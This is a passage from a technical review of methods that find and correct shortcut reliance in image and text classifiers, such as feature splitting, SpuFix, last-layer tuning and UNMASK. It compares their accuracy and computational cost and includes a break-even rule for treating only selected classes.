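Kim and colleagues also tested feature splitting on the three other datasets in the original paper. In Animals with Attributes, the classes are properties such as "spots" or "fish". The classifier is trained on 40 kinds of animal and tested on ten others. UnRel contains 1,071 photographs of objects in strange places, and the classifier trained on COCO-Stuff is tested on it without further training. Each cell gives the ordinary classifier's score, then the score after feature splitting.

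| Dataset and test images | Measure | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff, without companion | mAP | 24.5 → 28.8 | 23.9 → 28.1 |
| COCO-Stuff, with companion | mAP | 66.2 → 66.0 | 65.0 → 64.8 |
| DeepFashion, without companion | Top-3 recall | 4.9 → 9.2 | 7.0 → 12.2 |
| DeepFashion, with companion | Top-3 recall | 17.8 → 20.1 | 22.8 → 27.1 |
| Animals with Attributes, without companion | mAP | 19.4 → 20.8 | 19.5 → 19.2 |
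| Animals with Attributes, with companion | mAP | 72.2 → 72.8 | 69.0 → 68.6 |
| UnRel, three treated classes | mAP | 42.0 → 52.1 | 43.0 → 49.9 |

The reproduction confirmed the improvement on three datasets but not on Animals with Attributes. The UnRel result is weaker than it looks, because only three of the treated classes (cars, buses and skateboards) appear in UnRel. In the reproduction, nearly all of the gain came from skateboards, which rose from 14.5 to 36.7 on just 12 photographs. Cars rose from 70.0 to 70.8, and buses fell from 44.4 to 42.2.

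Kim and colleagues then tested the feature split and the extra weight separately on COCO-Stuff. On photographs without the companion, the ordinary classifier scored 23.9 mAP, the split alone 23.6, and the extra weight alone 24.0. The two together scored 28.1. The score dropped to 21.7 when they assigned 1,792 of the 2,048 features, instead of half, to photographs without the companion.

Two cruder corrections did surprisingly well. One deletes every training photograph in which a selected class appears with its companion, or 29,332 of the 82,783. In the reproduction, it scored 29.0 without the companion, more than feature splitting, but only 59.6 with it. The original study reported 28.4 without the companion and 28.7 with it, so the two studies disagree sharply on how much the deletion lowers the score when the companion is present.

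The other method gives photographs without the companion ten times the weight in the loss. On DeepFashion, it raised top-3 recall for the 20 corrected attributes from 7.0 to 29.5 without the companion and from 22.8 to 43.6 with it, far more than feature splitting did. However, its recall over all 250 attributes was 23.3, while the other methods scored between 23.8 and 24.3. Top-3 recall counts an attribute only if it is among the classifier's three highest guesses, so raising the scores of 20 attributes probably pushed others out of the top three.

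A classifier's mAP can also rise while it still misses most of the difficult photographs. Among photographs of skateboards without a person, Kim and colleagues found one that feature splitting recognised and the ordinary classifier missed, and 11 that both missed. For microwaves without an oven, the numbers were 3 and 131. The correction ranked the right photographs higher, but often not high enough for the classifier to report the object.

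### Tuning on the least typical photographs

Feature splitting needs to know which companion is missing. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues avoid this by using the spuriosity ranking of each class, which puts photographs with few of the usual shortcuts at the bottom. Their correction has four steps:

1. For each of the 357 classes with at least one known spurious feature, take the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity.
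2. Run these 35,700 photographs through the network once and store the features.
3. Continue training the final layer on the stored features, with all earlier layers frozen.
4. Stop when the average spurious gap falls below 5 points.

Like DFR, the method changes only the last layer, but it continues training the old layer instead of fitting a new one on balanced groups. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues expected such a small change to preserve more of the network's accuracy.

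The experiments covered five networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 points and validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on 100 random photographs from each of the same classes did not close the gap, so the benefit came from the choice of photographs rather than from extra training on those classes.

Another experiment used 100 photographs per class that the original network had misclassified, a choice inspired by methods such as JTT. This barely reduced the gap and lowered overall accuracy more. A misclassified photograph may be blurred or wrongly labelled, or show several objects, so an error is not a reliable sign that the shortcut is missing.

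A smaller gap can come from better accuracy on unusual photographs or from worse accuracy on typical ones. For example, if a model recognises 90% of otters in water and 70% of otters on land, and tuning changes these figures to 82% and 78%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4 but the average stays at 80%. Tuning had a similar effect here. Accuracy became roughly the same at every level of spuriosity, but on the most typical photographs it was well below that of the model tuned on random ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut will be absent when the model is used.

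The selection rule is also too broad, because it includes every class with a known spurious feature, even the 56 or so with a negative gap, such as "car wheel". The models already do better on the least typical photographs of these classes, so more training on them is unlikely to help. Correcting only the classes with a large positive gap would avoid this, but the experiment did not test a smaller selection.

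The effect on the other 643 classes is harder to judge from a drop in overall accuracy. The final layer has an output for each of the 1,000 classes, but the tuning photographs come from only 357. Standard training raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others, so this tuning probably makes the network less likely to choose an untreated class. Stopping early limits this effect, and adding some photographs of the untreated classes would be an obvious precaution.

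### Subtracting the shortcut from the class score

The methods above try to make the network recognise an object when its shortcut is missing. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the opposite error, in which the network detects an object when only its shortcut is present. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the class by itself. For example, four ImageNet classifiers labelled images of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

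Ordinary test accuracy can fail to reveal this error, because the shortcut never produces a wrong answer if every feeder in the test set has a hummingbird beside it. In other cases, two classes share a shortcut. For example, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains but are more common with fireboats, so the classifiers labelled many fountains as fireboats.

The search for harmful features starts from the way a network calculates a class score. The features in the second-to-last layer are multiplied by their weights for the class and added up, together with a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues apply principal component analysis to these weighted features, using the training photographs of one class at a time. This finds the directions in which the photographs differ most from each other. They can then write the score of class k for an image x as

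f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l. For hummingbirds, one component corresponds to the feeder, which is clearly visible in about 15% of the training photographs. The search then continues as follows:

1. For each of the 128 strongest components of a class, start from a plain grey image and alter it to increase that component's contribution.
2. Keep the ten components whose altered images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
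3. Show a person each altered image, the five training photographs with the highest contribution from that component, and heatmaps of the regions responsible.
4. Mark the component as spurious if the altered image and the photographs consistently show something other than the class object, and the heatmaps highlight that thing.

The search uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because the altered images are meaningful only for networks trained this way. Checking a class took about 45 seconds, or roughly 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person reviewed the list, which left 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

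The correction, SpuFix, subtracts the contribution of these components whenever it is positive:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

The sum runs over the spurious components of class k. Suppose the network scores a photograph of a bee on a feeder 9 for "hummingbird" and 6 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 4 of the 9. SpuFix lowers the "hummingbird" score to 5, so the network predicts "bee". If the feeder component contributed −1, the "hummingbird" score would stay at 9. SpuFix does not change the network's weights and requires no new labels once the search is complete.

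Unusually, SpuFix cannot reduce accuracy on the 767 untreated classes. It leaves their scores unchanged and can only lower the scores of treated classes, so an untreated class that had the highest score before the correction still has it afterwards. All of the lost accuracy must therefore be in the treated classes.

To measure the benefit, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 of the harmful features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature that show the feature but not the class object. They compare these with photographs of the class using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the class than to a random photograph with only the shortcut. A perfect network scores 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

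SpuFix raised the average AUC of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763. It improved 95 of the 100 classes, 49 of them by at least 0.1. The AUC for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the correction, the network usually gave a photograph of another storefront a higher "bookshop" probability than a photograph of a bookshop.

Test accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Since the untreated classes cannot lose accuracy, the 233 treated classes must have lost at least about 2.6 points on average. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of this loss desirable. In classes such as "puck", the object is often invisible in the cropped test image, and the network could only have classified those images correctly by using the shortcut.

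The dataset could favour the method, because Neuhaus and colleagues used the same components to find the photographs and to correct the network. They therefore collected ten more photographs for each of three classes without using a model. The correction reduced errors from 6 to 3 for feeders labelled "hummingbird", from 8 to 4 for canals and buildings labelled "gondola", and from 7 to 0 for American flags labelled "flagpole". The samples are small, but they suggest that the improvement does not depend on how the main dataset was collected.

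SpuFix can also be transferred to other networks. For each spurious component, it finds the direction in the new network's features that varies most closely with that component across the training photographs of the class, then subtracts the positive contribution along that direction. The gains were much smaller for most ordinary networks:

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
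|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| BEiT-L, trained first on ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

SpuFix helped the better networks less, partly because they had less room to improve. But it also closed a smaller share of the gap to a perfect AUC, only 8% in ConvNeXt-L compared with about 36% in the adversarially trained network. The transferred direction probably captures the shortcut less precisely than the original component. For ViT-B, training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, helped much more than SpuFix, raising the AUC from 0.850 to 0.917. Some shortcuts, such as flags and bird feeders, are classes of their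 own in that collection, so training on it teaches the network to distinguish them from flagpoles and hummingbirds.

A model can have a high AUC and still give many wrong answers, because AUC only compares probabilities. One ConvNeXt-L model had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gave the label "quill" to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting without a quill.

The choice of classes also depends on the search for spurious features. The search behind the spuriosity rankings had found none in 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car", so tuning on the least typical photographs would have left those classes uncorrected.

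### Repairing one class with counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues created a shortcut themselves, so they knew exactly what to remove, whereas nobody knows the full list of shortcuts in the ImageNet and COCO-Stuff studies. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel marker in the lower right corner of every automobile image. The labels remained correct, but the network came to rely on the marker. At the end of this stage, its accuracy on automobiles without the marker was only 48.3%.

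Shortcut sensitivity measures the dependence as the share of 9,000 test images from the other nine classes for which the network's prediction changes when the marker is added. It was 0.335 in the damaged network and 0.012 in the same network before the marker was introduced.

To repair the class, they continued training with k additional images. About half showed other classes with the marker and had their true labels, such as a marked frog labelled "frog". The rest were automobiles without the marker. Two controls used the same number of images. The matched control had the same images and labels without the markers, and the random control drew images from all classes. Each training run also included 5,000 general training images per epoch to keep the network from forgetting the other classes.

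| Additional images (k) | Sensitivity after counterexamples | After matched control | After random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

Zhang and colleagues chose k = 50 in advance as the main comparison. With that budget, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Increasing k to 200 reduced sensitivity further, but it remained well above 0.012.

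The controls separate the effect of the counterexamples from that of ordinary training. Without marked images, sensitivity still fell to about 0.25 regardless of k, probably because of the 5,000 general images in each epoch. At k = 50, sensitivity was 0.146 lower with the counterexamples than in the matched control. The difference had the same direction for all five starting networks, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with five pairs in this one-sided test.

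The cause of the rise in accuracy is less clear. The published controls cover sensitivity but not accuracy on automobiles, and the matched control also contains clean automobiles, so some of the 32-point improvement may come from training on clean automobiles again. In the same paper's experiments with this marker, accuracy on the class was about 90% before the marker appeared, so the repair was also incomplete by this measure.

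To check for side effects, they gave the same training to the undamaged network. Overall accuracy never fell by more than one point, and the largest drop in any single class was 0.74 points. This suggests that treating a healthy class by mistake may do little harm. But it does not show how the repair affected the other nine classes in the damaged network, which matters more for selective mitigation.

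The experiment is also easier than most practical cases. The marker is always in the same place, it has no legitimate connection to automobiles, and adding it to a frog takes one line of code. Making or finding a convincing photograph of skis without a skier takes more work.

### Limiting the share of altered images instead

*DFM-X* (2023) limits the correction mainly by how many training images it alters, rather than by which classes it treats. The X in the name is the percentage of images altered. The method uses the dominant frequency maps described in the previous section to keep only the frequencies in an image that matter for another class. The network then sees those frequencies paired with a different label, so they become less reliable as a shortcut.

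An average over all classes does not show which classes benefited, so good average accuracy when only a small share of images is altered would not be evidence for leaving most classes untreated.

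## What selection saves in computation, and when it saves nothing

*Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) selected classes to shorten training, whereas the studies in the previous section selected them for other reasons. The paper appears to be the only published study that reports both accuracy and training time for different numbers of treated classes, and it tests only two settings, all classes and the top 10%.

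Their experiments adapt CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of an apple pie". Adaptation methods such as CoCoOp and PromptSRC leave CLIP's own weights alone and train a small number of additional ones, here on 16 photographs per class. The correction for shortcuts has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, to list what is visible in the photographs of a class and which of those things are part of the object.
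2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the class from how closely a photograph matches each item on the list. The weight of an item shows how much the prediction depends on it.
3. Count an item outside the object as a shortcut if its weight is at least as large as that of the weakest core feature. For "apple pie", the shortcuts include forks, plates and tablecloths.
4. Generate 16 images of each shortcut with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and train the model to tell them apart from photographs of the class.

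Step 4 adds a loss term for every treated class, so the extra training time grows with the number of classes. To reduce it, Tian and colleagues ranked the classes by a dependence score, the spurious correlation ratio:

SCR = (mean weight of the shortcuts) / (mean weight of all listed items)

The ratio for "apple pie" is 67.29 / 37.44, or about 1.80. "Freight truck" has a higher shortcut weight, 82.16, but a lower ratio, 1.50, because its other items also have high weights. Step 4 was then applied only to the top 10% of classes. This table gives the results on ImageNet with a single GPU.

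| Adaptation method | Treated classes | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | None | 4 h 37 min | 73.10 |
| CoCoOp | Top 10% | 4 h 51 min | 74.02 |
| CoCoOp | All | 6 h 18 min | 74.21 |
| PromptSRC | None | 3 h 29 min | 74.01 |
| PromptSRC | Top 10% | 3 h 38 min | 75.20 |
| PromptSRC | All | 4 h 56 min | 75.46 |

Treating a tenth of the classes kept a little over 80% of the accuracy gained by treating all of them, and took 14% of the extra time with CoCoOp and 10% with PromptSRC. With CoCoOp, treating the remaining 90% of the classes added 87 minutes and only 0.19 points of accuracy.

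The time saved by selection is clearer than the accuracy lost. Accuracy here is the harmonic mean of two scores, one on the half of the classes used for training and one on the other half. The paper also lists the two scores separately. Their harmonic means match the table for the untreated models, but with all classes treated they come to about 73.8 for CoCoOp and 74.4 for PromptSRC, below the table's 74.21 and 75.46. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the loss it attributes to selection. Tian and colleagues also did not treat a random 10% of the classes for comparison. Some of the gain might therefore come from treating any classes at all, since one of the two scores covers classes that no correction could have targeted.

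On four smaller datasets, with roughly 100 to 200 classes each, selection saved very little time. CoCoOp's training took an average of 12 min 32 s without correction, 17 min 1 s with the full correction, and 14 min 16 s with the selective version. Correcting a tenth of the classes added 39% as much time as correcting all of them, which suggests that some of the added time does not depend on how many classes are corrected. Tian and colleagues recommend selection mainly for datasets as large as ImageNet.

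A related experiment in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) varies the number of subgroups instead of classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, reducing the number of subgroups from five to three lowered the mean accuracy of the two worst subgroups from 40.35% to 39.22%. The experiment does not compare training time.

### The three parts of the cost

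A simple model helps to predict when selection will save anything. It divides the total cost into three parts:

- D is the cost of ranking the classes.
- p is the cost of preparing the correction for one treated class. This may include editing images, labelling groups or searching for the shortcuts of that class.
- R is the cost of retraining.

Selective mitigation with K treated classes costs D + Kp + R. Treating all C classes without ranking them costs Cp + R.

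A developer usually has to spend D on every class, including those that will stay untreated, because a class can't be ranked until it has a score. The frequency search, for example, took 220 hours on ImageNet. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio tested each of its 5,500 frequency subsets on as many training images as ImageNet has test images, about 50,000, for a total of about 275 million classifications.

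Calculating the co-occurrence ratio can take far less computation. The classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on COCO-Stuff processed 40,504 test images in 5.6 minutes. Singh and colleagues calculated their ratios on a fifth of the training images, which that classifier would process in about two minutes. However, the classifier must not have been trained on those images. If the developer has to train a separate classifier for the ranking, D also includes most of a training run, and each run in the reproduction took 35 to 43 hours.

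R often does not fall with K, because the untreated classes stay in the training set. In the reproduction, for example, one epoch of standard training on COCO-Stuff took 12.9 minutes. Feature splitting, which treats 20 of the 171 classes, took 13.3 minutes, and giving extra weight to photographs without the companion took 12.9 minutes. The overlap penalty took 17.3 minutes and needed two GPUs instead of one.

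Only one correction shortened the epoch substantially, to 8.4 minutes. It deletes the photographs that show a selected class with its companion, which shrinks the training set and shortens the epoch by 35% each. Treating more classes this way would shorten training further but remove more of the data.

Text classifiers follow the same pattern. *NLPGuard* (2024) describes a method that reduces a classifier's use of words linked to protected attributes such as gender. In one example, the method looked for such words in 4,071 texts that a classifier had classified as "nurse". Removing the words from a training set of 255,700 examples took 29 seconds. Retraining then took 1.5 hours, as long as the original training, because the dataset was still the same size.

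R falls as K falls if the correction adds work for each treated class during training, as in step 4 of the method by Tian and colleagues, or if the training set contains only treated classes. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues tuned the last layer on 100 photographs from each of 357 classes, or 35,700 in total, whereas covering every ImageNet class would have taken 100,000. Training only on treated classes risks neglecting the others.

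### The break-even rule

If R is the same either way, selection is cheaper when

D + Kp + R < Cp + R

R cancels, which leaves

(C − K)p > D

The computation saved by not preparing the untreated classes must therefore exceed the computation used for the ranking. The example below sets D to the 220 hours of the frequency search. The other figures are invented: C = 1,000 classes, K = 50 treated classes, R = 100 hours, and two possible values of p.

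| Cost in hours | p = 1 hour | p = 0.1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 220 | 220 |
| Preparing 50 classes | 50 | 5 |
| Retraining | 100 | 100 |
| Selective total | 370 | 325 |
| Total for treating all 1,000 classes | 1,100 | 200 |

Selection saves 730 hours if preparing a class takes one hour, but adds 125 hours if it takes six minutes. The break-even point is about 14 minutes per class, which is the 220 hours of ranking divided by the 950 classes that selection skips. At six minutes per class, selection would not save time even with a smaller K, because preparing all 1,000 classes takes only 100 hours, less than half the time needed to rank them. With the older frequency search, which would take an estimated 8,500 hours, selection would save time only if preparing a class took about nine hours or more.

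Where R does depend on K, the rule becomes

(C − K)p + (R_C − R_K) > D

where R_C is the cost of retraining with all classes treated and R_K the cost with K treated.

### Adjusting the rule

D should include only the work that a developer could skip by treating every class. In the method by Tian and colleagues, finding the shortcuts by querying GPT-4V took 1 hour 30 minutes on ImageNet, but the correction needs the list of shortcuts even when every class is treated. Ranking the classes then takes only one division per class, so D is close to zero. D also excludes the search by Neuhaus and colleagues, because a developer must find a harmful feature before subtracting it.

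The training times in the first table also exclude image generation, which took 3 hours 50 minutes on ImageNet. The ranking does not use the generated images, so a developer could rank the classes first and generate images only for the top 10%. This should take about 23 minutes, because Tian and colleagues found that generation time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, especially the number of classes. It would save almost three and a half hours, more than twice what selection saved in a training run, and would justify the ranking even if all 90 minutes of querying counted towards D. However, this saving occurs only once, while the saving in training time recurs with every new run.

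Hours also differ in price. Suppose an hour of GPU time costs $2 and an hour of an annotator's time costs $20 (both figures are invented). In the example with p = 0.1, leaving out 950 classes saves 95 hours. If those are annotation hours, leaving them out saves $1,900 and the 220 GPU hours for the ranking cost $440, so selection is cheaper even though it takes more hours. For a correction that needs human work, the rule should therefore compare costs in money, not hours.

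Finding a good K can take more computation than ranking the classes. Tian and colleagues chose 10% empirically, and another dataset may need a different share. A developer who tries three values of K has to retrain three times, while treating every class requires only one retraining. In the invented example with p = 0.3 hours, selection with K = 50 takes 335 hours and treating every class takes 400, but two more training runs raise the selective total to at least 535.

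Other settings need tuning too, whichever classes the developer treats. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) compared running times on about 40,000 coloured images of handwritten digits. A single run of its method, TAB, took up to 2.5 times as long as standard training. The full search for JTT's settings took 14.8 times as long as TAB's. Choosing a correction with few settings to tune may therefore save more computation than reducing K.

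### Savings that leave no class out

The break-even rule compares selective mitigation with applying the same correction to every class. Some methods avoid most of the computation per class or make retraining take little computation, so they can correct all classes at once.

Last-layer retraining reduces R the most. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layers of large ImageNet models in minutes on a single GPU, because this amounts to fitting a logistic regression. The method shortens retraining with or without selection, so it does not change the difference between the two totals in the example. It also does not reduce the work of finding or labelling examples in which the shortcut fails.

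*ShortcutProbe* avoids that labelling. In this method, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for features that lead a model to give images from different classes the same label. If the model labels a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, for example, that image probably shares the lake with the real waterbirds. The method has two stages:

1. Train a small detector on stored features. It projects the features of each image onto a few shared directions, chosen so that the projection alone still produces the model's prediction. The detector learns from images that the model correctly assigned to a class and images that it wrongly assigned to the same class.
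2. Retrain the last layer to classify the images correctly while making the projected features useless for the prediction.

The second stage minimises λ × L_ori / L_spu, where L_ori is the loss on the full features, L_spu is the loss on the projected features and λ is a fixed weight. The ratio falls when the model gets better at classifying the images and worse at predicting the label from the shortcut.

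The method needs little computation because the feature extractor stays frozen. In an invented example with 2,048 features and ten directions, the detector would have 20,480 parameters, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The two stages cover all classes together, so the method doesn't search each class separately. It needs held-out images that the model has not memorised, and the developer must tune the number of directions. With too few, the detector misses shortcuts, and with too many it also captures irrelevant information.

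The method in *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples* (Le, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the need for annotation, and it does not need a balanced held-out set. It identifies a small set of examples in which the model relies on a shortcut, finds the neurons most responsible, and limits their influence during training.

The memorisation-guided method of Fazla and Hashemi saves time by keeping its first stage short, which is possible because networks learn easy shortcuts early. This stage trains a deliberately biased model, and after each epoch it gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly those in which the shortcut agrees with the label. A second model then learns what the biased one missed, and the losses of the two models give separate scores for the shortcut and the core feature.

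The scoring takes about 1.1 times as much computation as standard training, compared with 2 times for common two-stage methods. Training a classifier on the selected examples requires another run, which adds about 0.1 if it uses 10% of the data and the same number of epochs, for a total of roughly 1.2 times. On Waterbirds, a selection of that size raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 11.33 points.

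SilverLining, a 2026 method, instead cleans the training images once. It masks the image regions that a small detector identifies as shortcuts, and weakens suspicious frequencies by blending in frequencies from other images. *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* compares its training time with that of other methods on 10,000 chest X-rays. This table gives the times in minutes.

| Method | First stage | Preparing data | Final training | Total | Peak memory |
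|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | – | 14.00 | 14.00 | 7.18 GB |
| GroupDRO | – | – | 13.82 | 13.82 | 7.18 GB |
| JTT | 14.04 | 0.37 | 3.51 | 17.92 | 7.18 GB |
| SilverLining | 2.92 | 1.78 | 13.54 | 18.24 | 16.77 GB |

SilverLining takes 18.24 minutes, 30% more than standard training, but later models can reuse the cleaned images. A second model would need only the 13.54 minutes of final training, while JTT would have to repeat all of its stages. The table leaves out the time needed to label the groups for GroupDRO, which otherwise appears to add no time. SilverLining also needs some images known to lack the shortcut.

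Ratios like these are hard to compare between papers. Two-stage methods usually take twice as long as standard training, but JTT took only 1.28 times as long here because this experiment fine-tuned the first model for five epochs instead of training a second one.

Selection is harder to justify when these methods are available. In the invented example with p = 1 hour, selection reduced the total from 1,100 hours to 370. With R at 100 hours, a two-stage method that treats all classes together would take only 200 hours, and one with a factor of 1.2 would take 120. Selection is still worthwhile if the faster methods fail to remove the shortcut. Last-layer retraining, for example, fails when the frozen layers have merged the shortcut with a core feature.

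A developer can also reduce the computation needed for preparation in every class. Tian and colleagues halved the number of steps Stable Diffusion uses per image, from 100 to 50. On four datasets, the average generation time fell from 31 to 16 minutes, while accuracy fell only from 67.09 to 66.97. With 25 steps, the time fell to 9 minutes, but accuracy dropped to 66.05.

### Screening before an expensive test

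A developer can also reduce computation by using a test that needs little of it to decide where to run one that needs more. *UNMASK* does this for shortcuts in text. A language model proposes possible shortcuts and, for each one, writes a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. One candidate is the word "never", which is associated with the label "contradiction" in a collection of sentence pairs.

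The screening is the significance test described earlier. In this example, it checks whether the classifier chooses "contradiction" unusually often for real training texts that contain "never" but have a different correct label. The test takes almost no time to run, and all candidates can share one set of predictions. Candidates that fail are dropped.

The screening cannot prove that the word causes the error, because texts with "never" may differ from the others in other ways. The surviving candidates therefore go through a more expensive test:

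1. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the shortcut with as few changes as possible.
2. The code checks that the shortcut is gone.
3. A second language model checks that the meaning is the same.
4. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. The classifier processes both versions. If the probability of the associated label falls by a sufficient and statistically significant amount, the candidate counts as a real shortcut.

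Testing 200 texts (an invented number) for one candidate would take at least 400 calls to language models, and more if some rewrites fail. Screening out a candidate saves all of those calls.

The saving depends on how many candidates are false. On the sentence pairs, *UNMASK* confirmed nine of ten candidates for the language model BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. If all ten went through the screening, it could have avoided at most one compute-intensive test for BERT and four for RoBERTa. On sentiment classification, the method found no shortcut that the classifier used, and correcting for the candidates anyway did not help.

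Selection could also shorten the ranking of classes. Suppose a quick score takes 5 hours and narrows 1,000 classes to 200 (again invented numbers). Running the frequency search on images from only those 200 classes should take about a fifth of the 220 hours, or 44, so D falls to 49 hours. In the example with p = 0.1, the selective total drops from 325 hours to 154, which is less than the 200 for treating every class. But the quick score may miss classes the frequency search would have found. A co-occurrence ratio, for instance, is unlikely to detect dependence on texture.

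### Many classes and expensive corrections

Selection by class helps most clearly when there are many classes and each one needs a lot of work, such as collecting photographs. Suppose a developer wants 50 photographs of each COCO-Stuff class without the class it usually appears with, and finding and checking each photograph takes five minutes (an invented figure). That is about 4.2 hours per class, or 712 hours for all 171 classes and 83 hours for the 20 most dependent. If a suitable classifier already exists, calculating the co-occurrence ratios takes only minutes, so selection saves almost all of the 629-hour difference.

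With two classes, as in Waterbirds, selection can save the work of preparing one class at most. With feature splitting, it saves almost no computation even on COCO-Stuff, because that correction uses labels and photographs already in the dataset and an epoch takes about as long as in standard training. The reason to restrict feature splitting to 20 classes is to protect accuracy, since it lowered accuracy on several of the classes it treated.

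## Why treating the class with the errors can make it worse

A class can lose accuracy because of how the network learned a different class. An ordinary classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest, so it can call a wheel a "car" even when the "wheel" score is high. Correcting "wheel" may then achieve nothing. In one ImageNet experiment, changing the training of the classes that had lost accuracy lowered their accuracy by another 11 points.

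### One mistake counts for two classes

A false negative of class k is an image of k that the classifier labels as something else. A false positive of class l is an image of something else that the classifier labels l. If X_k is the set of test images of class k, and f(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, then

FN_k = number of images x in X_k with f(x) ≠ k

FP_l = number of images x outside X_l with f(x) = l

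A wheel labelled "car" is a false negative for "wheel" and a false positive for "car". In this invented example, the test set has 100 images of each class.

| True class | Labelled "car" | Labelled "wheel" | Labelled "road sign" | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 97 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| Wheel | 28 | 70 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Road sign | 1 | 1 | 98 | 2 | 3 |

False negatives and false positives both total 35 because each mistake is a false negative for one class and a false positive for another. A class's accuracy counts only its false negatives, so "car" looks fine at 97% even though the model mislabels 28 wheels as cars. *Spuriosity Rankings* found a real case of this kind, in which models did worse on "car wheel" when the body of the car was visible.

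A class's counts of misses and false positives do not show which classes the model assigned its missed images to. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a four-class model that recognises 13 trucks, misses 137, and wrongly labels 5 other images "truck". All 137 missed trucks are false positives for the other three classes, but only the full confusion matrix shows how many were assigned to each.

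### Sparing the damaged classes

The best evidence on class competition comes from random resized cropping, a form of data augmentation (altering the training images to give the network more variety). It cuts a random rectangle out of a photograph, resizes it to the standard size and keeps the original label. The setting s is the smallest share of the photograph the rectangle may cover, so a lower s means stronger cropping. The usual value is 8%, so the network sometimes has to recognise a car from one door or one wheel.

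Strong cropping raises average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it for some classes. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared it with a fixed crop from the centre of the photograph and found that it reduced accuracy for about 12.3% of classes. "Cassette player" lost 22 points and "maillot", a swimsuit, lost 21. They saw no pattern in the names of the affected classes.

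Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured similar losses. As they strengthened the cropping from 100% to 8%, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". To prevent this, they tried cropping only the photographs of classes that benefit. The harmed classes still lost accuracy at about the same pace, even though none of their own photographs were cropped.

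Their explanation is that cropping constrains the whole network. The spared classes made up only 1% to 5% of the total, so sparing them hardly changed that constraint.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) attribute the errors to the augmentation of other classes. A crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car", and the network learns from such crops to call wheels cars. Exempting "wheel" from cropping leaves these car crops in the training set and removes the close-ups labelled "wheel", which probably helped the network tell the two classes apart.

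In a replication, sparing the damaged classes lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%. In the original study, the remedy only failed to help, so part of this fall may come from details of the replication's training. For example, the replication trained on images 176 pixels wide but tested on images of 224. Objects from the spared classes therefore looked larger in the test than in training, which may have made them resemble the cropped classes. The replication did not test this possibility.

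### Adjusting the classes that attract errors

Kirichenko and colleagues then reduced the cropping for the classes that had begun to attract errors:

1. Train networks at several cropping strengths and count the false positives of every class at each strength.
2. For each class l, calculate how far strong cropping raised that count: ΔFP_l = FP_l(8%) − min_s FP_l(s).
3. Select the m classes with the largest increase.
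4. Give each selected class the strength with the fewest errors of both kinds, s*_l = argmin_s [FP_l(s) + FN_l(s)].
5. Train a new network from scratch, with s at 8% for all other classes.

Step 4 counts both kinds of error because weaker cropping can also add errors. Without any cropping, the network would see less variety in cars and might miss more of them. Suppose "car" has 30 false positives and 8 false negatives at 8%, 18 and 11 at 40%, and 14 and 20 at 80%. The totals are 38, 29 and 34, so the rule gives 40%, even though 80% has the fewest false positives.

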